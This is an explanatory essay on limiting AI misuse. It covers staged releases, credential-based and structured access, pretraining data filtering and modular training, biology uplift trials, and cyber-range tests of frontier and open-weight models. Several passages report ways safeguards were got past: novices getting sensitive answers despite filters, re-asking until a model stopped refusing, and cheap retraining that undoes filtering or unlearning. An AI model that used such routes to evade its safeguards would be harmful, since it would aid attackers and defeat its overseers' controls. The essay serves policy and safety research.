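In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released larger versions in May and August, gave some outside researchers early access, and published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

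Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity, and of making it harder for others to check its work. The delay also depended on nobody else building an equivalent model. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released a model of the same size that they had trained to copy GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI had described its method well enough for outsiders to attempt this, so withholding the weights kept a model of this size from the public for about six months.

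There may be no known misuse of GPT-2 because it was not very useful to criminals, or because the delay gave others time to prepare, for instance by building tools to detect its text. A single release is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. Nor does the GPT-2 case show that warnings about later models are equally exaggerated, since a model that rambles after a few paragraphs is a poor test of the danger from one that finds software flaws.

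In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through an API and kept the weights private. This let OpenAI keep control of the model and charge for access, whereas the staged release of GPT-2 had only delayed the company's loss of control.

### Doctorow and the general-purpose computer

In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gives a reason to expect software restrictions to fail. He asks why lawmakers who know little about engineering can regulate cars sensibly but not computers. A law can ban hands-free phones in cars, and the cars will still be cars. But nobody would regulate wheels to stop bank robbers from escaping, because no one can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Doctorow argues that computers are like wheels in this respect, although lawmakers see them as being like cars.

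A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory. Doctorow argues that nobody knows how to make one that runs every program except those the law forbids. The closest anyone can get is an ordinary computer with extra software that watches what the owner does and stops forbidden programs. Since the owner might remove this software, it has to be hidden or protected from the owner, which makes it spyware. Sony did something like this when it put hidden software on 6 million music CDs to interfere with copying.

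A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 supports part of this argument. It implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will behave in some forbidden way. A list of banned programs doesn't solve the problem, because people can rewrite a program to look different but do the same thing. However, the theorem rules out only a perfect filter, and imperfect filters such as antivirus programs are still useful.

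Doctorow's history of copy protection shows why an imperfect filter may not be enough. Software companies in the 1980s made their disks hard to copy, which annoyed paying customers. Pirates got round the protection easily, and once one expert had done so, everyone else could download the result. Doctorow expects some future programs to frighten even him, but he thinks banning them will fail and lead to surveillance.

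The first half of this argument largely doesn't apply to models on a company's servers. The company owns the computer, so it can inspect and refuse requests without installing anything on the user's machine. EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing*, an early reply to Doctorow, predicted that storage and heavy processing would move from people's own computers to the cloud, where most people now use AI.

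AI models can also resemble cars more than computers do. For example, a developer can restrict questions about pathogens and leave nearly all other use unaffected. Finding software flaws is closer to Doctorow's wheel, because programmers need the same skill to repair their own code. Removing that skill would make the model worse at much of its ordinary work.

The second half of the argument, about surveillance, applies to these models with some force. A company can enforce its limits only by reading what people ask or running a program that scans it. Users may know this and accept it, unlike the people who bought Sony's CDs, but they also ask AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Monitoring only the most dangerous subjects would protect more of their privacy, though a filter would still have to scan each request to identify its subject.

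Open-weight models are much closer to the computers Doctorow had in mind. They run on people's own machines, where the developer cannot see the requests. One person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version with everyone, much as the pirates did. To stop a forbidden use, a government would have to monitor people's own computers or prevent them from getting the weights.

The main exception is the computing power that the largest open-weight models need. Many users rent it from cloud companies, which can check who their customers are. This physical bottleneck offers less protection as smaller models gain abilities that once required a large one.

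## Designs for selective access, and tests of them

A vaccine researcher and someone designing a virus can ask the same question about viral surface proteins, so a company can't always tell from the wording whether to answer. Wybitul calls refusing an honest user an over-refusal. Answering a dishonest one, which may help them do harm, is an under-refusal.

Many existing safeguards can't avoid both errors because they rely only on the conversation, and removing a subject from the model withholds it from every user. Designs for selective access therefore use evidence about the user from outside the conversation.

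### Structured access

The idea goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Shevlane pointed out that an AI model is a tool as well as information, and that people can use a tool without having a copy of it. He thought AI developers had been asking the wrong question by mostly debating which information to publish and which to keep secret.

Shevlane argues that secrecy alone works badly for a dual-use tool because no amount of information lets people do only good things with it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would be offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This blocked harmless uses along with offensive ones, while anyone who had the code could use the chatbot without restriction.

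Structured access instead keeps the model with the developer and needs two kinds of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing those limits or building their own version without them. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI treated some applications as generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. Its staff judged sensitive applications, such as writing social media posts, case by case. The company could monitor use for breaches and change the rules later.

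Shevlane said little about what evidence applicants should provide. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests a statement of intended use, which reviewers would assess much as universities assess dual-use research. It also suggests closer checks on customers with ties to high-risk jurisdictions. A statement of intended use is much stronger evidence if the reviewer can confirm it with an employer or university.

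One objection is that structured access gives developers too much power. Shevlane answers that governments could set the rules, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Open release is not clearly more democratic, because it lets each person use a model freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. This is a good answer in principle, but someone whom a company refuses today has no appeal unless a government or an independent body provides one.

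### Matching answers to credentials

In Wybitul's scheme, experts divide a field into small pieces of knowledge and rate each by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. In the scheme's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, but users must pass an identity check to see protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR and hold a biosafety certificate to see details of viral surface proteins.

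When the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. If the user lacks it, the system refuses and names the credential needed. If the classification is uncertain, the system can log the exchange in more detail and hold the answer for a further safety review. Judging answers may work better than judging requests, since the biology filters that Wintermute and colleagues tested seemed to react mostly to the wording of requests.

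A company could start by asking for credentials only where it now refuses everyone. Wybitul considers this a strict improvement, because no user loses anything and some gain access. That is true for users, but safety then depends on the quality of the checks, since a dishonest person with a valid certificate would get answers that nobody gets now. Reducing under-refusals is harder, because the company must add a check for answers that anyone can now get, which slows honest users down.

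The scheme links people's real names to their questions, so a leak could be very damaging. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' identities. Some countries also don't issue suitable certificates. Wybitul proposes that staff approve applicants from those countries individually, which is the closest the scheme comes to an appeal. The scheme fails if a harmful project needs only knowledge that ordinary work also needs, because then no category separates the two.

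### Differential access for cyber defence

Refusing a request can also make people less safe, because defenders may go without tools that attackers get elsewhere. Differential access, a cyber defence strategy from June 2025, therefore aims to give defenders an advantage as well as keep attackers out.

The developer first rates the model's skills on a scale from 0, for no cybersecurity skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer goes by the 5. It then chooses among three approaches:

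- **Promote access**, for lower-risk models: the developer releases the model widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with discounts and training.
- **Manage access**, for riskier models: vetted defenders get more functions than the public, in tiers.
- **Deny by default**, for the most dangerous models: only a select few defenders get access.

Defenders qualify for access based on how well they can use and protect the tool, and how much other people depend on them. The maker of a phone operating system does well on both counts, and its repairs reach a huge number of people. A small water company matters a great deal to its customers but may have nobody who can operate the tool, so it might benefit more if the developer gave access to a security firm that serves many such companies.

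The developer checks an applicant's legal status and security practices, and sometimes the backgrounds of individual staff. It may also log how often users run the model, when they sign in, and what they ask. Defenders have good reason to resist having their requests logged, since these may reveal clients' secrets or weaknesses in their own networks. Some forms of encryption would let the developer analyse usage without reading the data. A developer may also have to vet its own competitors, which is a good reason to leave the decision to an independent body that could also hear appeals.

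At the strictest level, the owner can run the model on other people's behalf. For example, the owner could simulate an attack on a power company's network and report the weaknesses without giving the company the model. The owner would then learn a great deal about how to attack that network. The strategy can also fail if too few defenders get access, because schools, hospitals and water companies with little money for security may fall further behind.

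### Managed access to biological AI tools

Biological tools raise a different problem, because their developers often publish the weights. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. It proposes sorting tools into four risk levels, with stricter conditions for downloading a tool than for using it through an API.

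| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
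| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory results | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user must pass a firmer identity check, such as a video call or government identification, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer also checks grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

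An API lets the host log requests and notice unusual patterns. It can also widen access, because users don't need their own powerful computers or the skill to install the model. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can only rely on a licence that forbids sharing it.

Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews and a workshop with experts, so it reflects informed opinion rather than the results of a trial. They warn that legitimacy checks tend to favour well-known institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research will make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello call for transparent, consistent criteria, but their framework does not include an appeals process.

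### Biosecurity Data Levels

Controls can start earlier still, with training data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. The proposal borrows from rules that protect the privacy of people who give genetic data to researchers, according to Fordham University's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*.

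| Level | Data covered | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on volume |
| 2 | Properties of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Verified identity and a hardware key |
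| 3 | Properties of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Virus variants more dangerous than known natural ones, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study medical records.

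The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues has the clearest provision for appeals. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and an independent body would hear appeals. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and the appeals because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and their decisions are very hard to challenge. A new Pathogen Data Board would write rules that also bind privately funded scientists.

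The levels would apply only to new data, so anything already public would stay public. They also rest on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for building dangerous models. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this works widely. Their proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. That would help vaccine developers, but someone would have to decide quickly which outbreaks qualify.

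### Can academic laboratories afford it?

Managing access takes much more work than uploading files to a website. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia doubts that university laboratories, which build many of the latest biological models, will do this work. Promotion committees took years to start rewarding open-source software, and most would not give similar credit for a managed release. The laboratory would also have to keep paying to run the service.

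Carter and Butchello's interviews support the point about cost. Small organisations mentioned cloud computing bills, legal fees for licences and the staff time needed to check users. Laboratories with high staff turnover would struggle to apply even simple checks consistently.

The usual reply is that laboratories should share the service. Shevlane had already suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets access. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for computing and new platforms. They note that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which supports vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure research environment that small laboratories could use, with fees supporting its running costs.

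These address the problem of cost well if someone funds them, but they do less about promotion. Most journals also expect authors to make their data and tools openly available, so a scientist who restricts access may find it harder to publish. One participant in the NTI project suggested that journals themselves support managed platforms, which would help with both problems if promotion committees continued to value the resulting publications.

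### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer has less need to vet users if the model never learns the dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In one version they removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. In another, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

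O'Brien and colleagues tested how durable the effect was by retraining the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied with a question, so filtering cannot be the only safeguard.

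Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran a similar test on narrow tools. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins while leaving their performance on other proteins largely unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. In predicting the effects of mutations, the increase in size improved filtered models only 36% as much as unfiltered ones for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, and performance on some other viral families barely changed.

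Retraining on the missing proteins restored performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. Filtering is therefore much more durable than the alternatives, but it is still weak protection for an open-weight model against someone with the data and skill to retrain it.

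Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their results give some support to the Biosecurity Data Levels, because the models learned little about one viral family from data on others. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, and the levels would not cover it.

### Separable modules

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including the vaccine researcher. A company could train one model with virology and another without, but each further combination of subjects would need its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), that produces all the combinations in one run.

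GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to an ordinary language model, called the core. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions of text, and GRAM controls which weights change. When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict it together. The module's weights always change, but the core's change only some of the time (half the time in the main test), so much of the specialist knowledge collects in the module.

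Training on general text always changes the core's weights. A randomly chosen module sometimes runs alongside the core, so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the company can switch each module on or off for each user, so four modules give 16 combinations.

Wybitul had proposed a similar but purely theoretical design in 2025. The model would activate its virology module when a question required it, which would trigger the credential check. With GRAM, the company chooses the modules in advance, so it doesn't need to recognise the subject of each question.

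Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. Their main test used models with 800 million parameters and scored each one against an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary one, while 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training.

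GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, with a fifth of the training compute. When only half the training text had subject labels, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did, averaging 0.60 on removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. The filter left unlabelled virology text in the general training data, while much of what GRAM learned from such text seems to have been stored in its virology module.

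Roland and colleagues also tried unlearning, which trains a finished model to perform badly on a chosen subject. A little retraining mostly reversed the unlearning, while GRAM resisted about as well as filtering. But they retrained on only about half a million tokens, compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so the test is weak evidence about a determined attempt. Resistance to retraining matters less if the company keeps the weights private, because users then can't retrain the model without its permission.

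A score of 0.60 is far from ignorance. Much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which the core keeps. Larger models gave more encouraging results. Across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, scores on removed subjects fell as the models grew, and GRAM's scores stayed close to those from filtering. But Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once each, and GRAM's score for retained virology at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend.

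Nobody has shown that the trend continues in the much larger models that leading companies offer. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help with a real task. The cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the general training data, so the test doesn't show that a developer could remove the ability to find software flaws and leave programming skill intact. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

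Other researchers are working on related methods. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), text on the restricted subject never changes the weights the developer intends to keep. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised parts. Its method moves a model's existing hazardous knowledge into parts the developer can remove.

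### One virologist's request

These designs could work together. For example, a virologist developing a vaccine at a small university might want help from a model on a company's servers. The company keeps the virology module off by default.

A researcher applies for access with her university email address, government identification, a list of publications, her biosafety certificate and a project description. The company's reviewer has never heard of her university, so he looks up the laboratory and phones a colleague of hers who knows the work. He also confirms the certificate with the authority that issued it. The company has promised a decision within two weeks. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and she can appeal to an independent panel.

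The company approves a researcher for virology until her grant ends, but not for cybersecurity or nuclear physics. It switches on the virology module for her account. She signs in with a hardware key, so a thief would need more than her password.

She asks which features human antibodies recognise on a viral surface protein. The model drafts an answer, and a classifier places it in the high-risk category. The system finds her certificate on file and releases the answer within seconds. A user without the certificate would see a message explaining how to apply.

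The company logs the time, her account and the category of the answer. It stores the text of the exchange separately, and staff may open it only for an investigation. If her account suddenly sent thousands of requests, or someone signed in from an unexpected country, staff would contact her before deciding whether to suspend the account.

Her certificate shows that an authority trusts her to handle pathogens safely, but not what she intends to do with the answer. If she meant harm, she could pass every check without lying about her identity, job or training. The company would then have to rely on noticing something unusual in her later requests.

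## Experiments on what AI adds to misuse, and how soon restricted abilities spread

Limiting access to a model prevents harm only if the model adds something to what a misuser could already do and the misuser can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Researchers have tested both conditions since 2025. The experiments on what AI adds are most developed in biology, and the best measurements of how fast abilities spread come from computer security.

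### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is hard to judge from ordinary use, because people who choose to use AI for laboratory work may already be more skilled or more determined than those who don't. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. One group gets the AI models and the control group gets only the internet. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average, so a big difference in their results is probably due to the models. Because the control group has the internet, the trial measures marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond what the internet already allows.

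The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Three of the tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

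Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors didn't know who had used AI. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they could not later pick whichever result looked most striking.

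Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times it.

The AI group did better on other measures. In that group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance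 novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that was not statistically significant, which seems fair.

The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

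METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and took part in the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). Several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about.

Forecasters expect the risk of an outbreak to rise by less than AI's uplift in the laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. One reason for the difference may be that most people who could cause an outbreak don't want to, and AI doesn't change that.

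### Novices and experts at a computer

Results on written tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that need only a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with AI or without it.

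Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had answered four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate their ability. The written questions relied on only ten novices, so the results depend heavily on who those ten were. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

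AI companies run similar trials before releasing their models. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found that Claude 4 gave notable help in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Early company trials often had only eight to ten participants.

Anthropic later also tested PhD-level biologists. Those who used Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly twice as well at planning the reconstruction of a virus as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, with 33 participants, experts with AI earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those without it. Assessors did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

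### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The laboratory trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues both used leading models from mid-2025, so a difference in the models is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap more likely exists because a written test only requires right answers, while laboratory work also requires people to keep bacteria out of a flask, notice that cells look unhealthy and work out which of yesterday's actions went wrong. People learn much of this by practice and find it hard to put into words.

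Novices may also fail to use a model's full abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. METR adds that 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model to find the fault. But novices can't easily tell when a model is wrong, and a wrong answer matters more in a laboratory, where it can waste a week, than in a test, where it loses one mark.

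An improvement in a single step is also hard to detect in the outcome of a long project. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project. The chance of completing all ten is about 11%. A model that makes one step certain to succeed raises this only to 13%, but a model that raises the chance at every step to 90% increases the chance of finishing to 35%. Later models could therefore have a much larger effect than the small one found in 2025, if they help a little with every step.

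The laboratory trial also leaves out trained biologists, who may matter most. They already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, so good advice could take them further. METR says that trials in which teams of experts work on new designs would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

Trials are slow, too. Setting up Active Site's experiment took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether quick written tests, which companies can repeat for every model, are a good guide to real ability. This would be reasonable for a model on a company's servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. As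 METR acknowledges, it would not work for an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.

### What a cyber range measures

In computer security, an AI model can do the work itself, so researchers can learn a lot without recruiting human participants. They often test how far a model can carry an attack on its own in a cyber range, a simulated computer network with weaknesses arranged in a sequence. The score is the number of steps the model completes before it gets stuck or reaches its computing limit.

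The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all of them, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

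Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A decision about who should have access to a model can therefore become outdated when the model is updated under the same name.

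Real networks are harder to attack than these ranges were. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would have to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The scores may also be too low in one respect, because the model was still making progress when it reached its computing limit, and an attacker with more money might get further.

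Tests on a range also have no control group, so they show what a model can do alone, but not how much better a criminal would do with it than with existing software and models. The closest substitute is a comparison with earlier models, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) makes across about fifteen tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it as separate skills. On exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that sceptics who had said the two models were equally good had relied on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

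The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their own software, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws at that level of spending. Results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, provide some support for this. After its maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

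Epoch AI thinks the claims about Mythos were not just hype. Withholding Mythos Preview probably kept attackers from an ability to exploit flaws that they could not get elsewhere, but it did less to stop them from finding flaws. Even a reporter with no coding experience found one in 2026 with two free models. The restriction also disadvantaged defenders who were left out, because a model that can exploit a flaw can confirm that the flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms.

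### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In practice, a restriction on a leading model lasts until someone releases the weights of an equally capable one. To estimate how long that takes, AISI gives the same tests to open-weight and closed models, matches each open model with a closed one that did about as well, and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

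Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the type of test. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, so its gap there was longer than AISI's headline figure. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them.

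Open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards made little difference to the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would match the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Tests of the next major release suggested that they would not do so soon. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.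 Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 real flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models gained full control over what the attacked program does, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, likewise found that the model was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the hardest challenges.

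Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, which was only five months older. Kimi K3 looked far behind mainly because the leading models had improved so much in those five months. A model can therefore look far behind in its scores even when it lags the leading models by only a few months.

The Decoder, an AI news site, suggested that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at exploitation than in its general abilities. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so anyone who trained a model on Claude's public answers would collect very few on that subject. If so, restricting a dangerous subject makes that ability harder to copy as well as harder to use. But the evidence is indirect, and any protection of this kind did not last long.

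Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI tested the models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures than its earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attempts on a small company network and Mythos 5 completed two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed the hardest range, although two newer OpenAI models had.

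The difference between three successes and two is too small to show which model is better, but it is good evidence that they are roughly equal on this kind of task. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. The ranges had no active human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Months behind |
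|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5, counting to the release of the weights |

Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was announced in April, when selected defenders first got access, and an open-weight model of broadly similar ability followed about seven months later.

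Moonshot caught up by training an existing model further. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves a model's performance on particular kinds of task. The company announced K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3. AISI tested the two models on different ranges, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the episode is a reason not to assume that a wide gap at one release will remain at the next.

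### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the value of restricting a model lies in the delay before an equally capable open model arrives, even if that takes only months. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that building the best AI model gets more expensive each year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. What once needed one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, because a model that can help a novice attack a power grid can still do so when better models exist. A government trying to keep that ability from everyone indefinitely would have to monitor more and more people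 and ever smaller computers, with less and less success.

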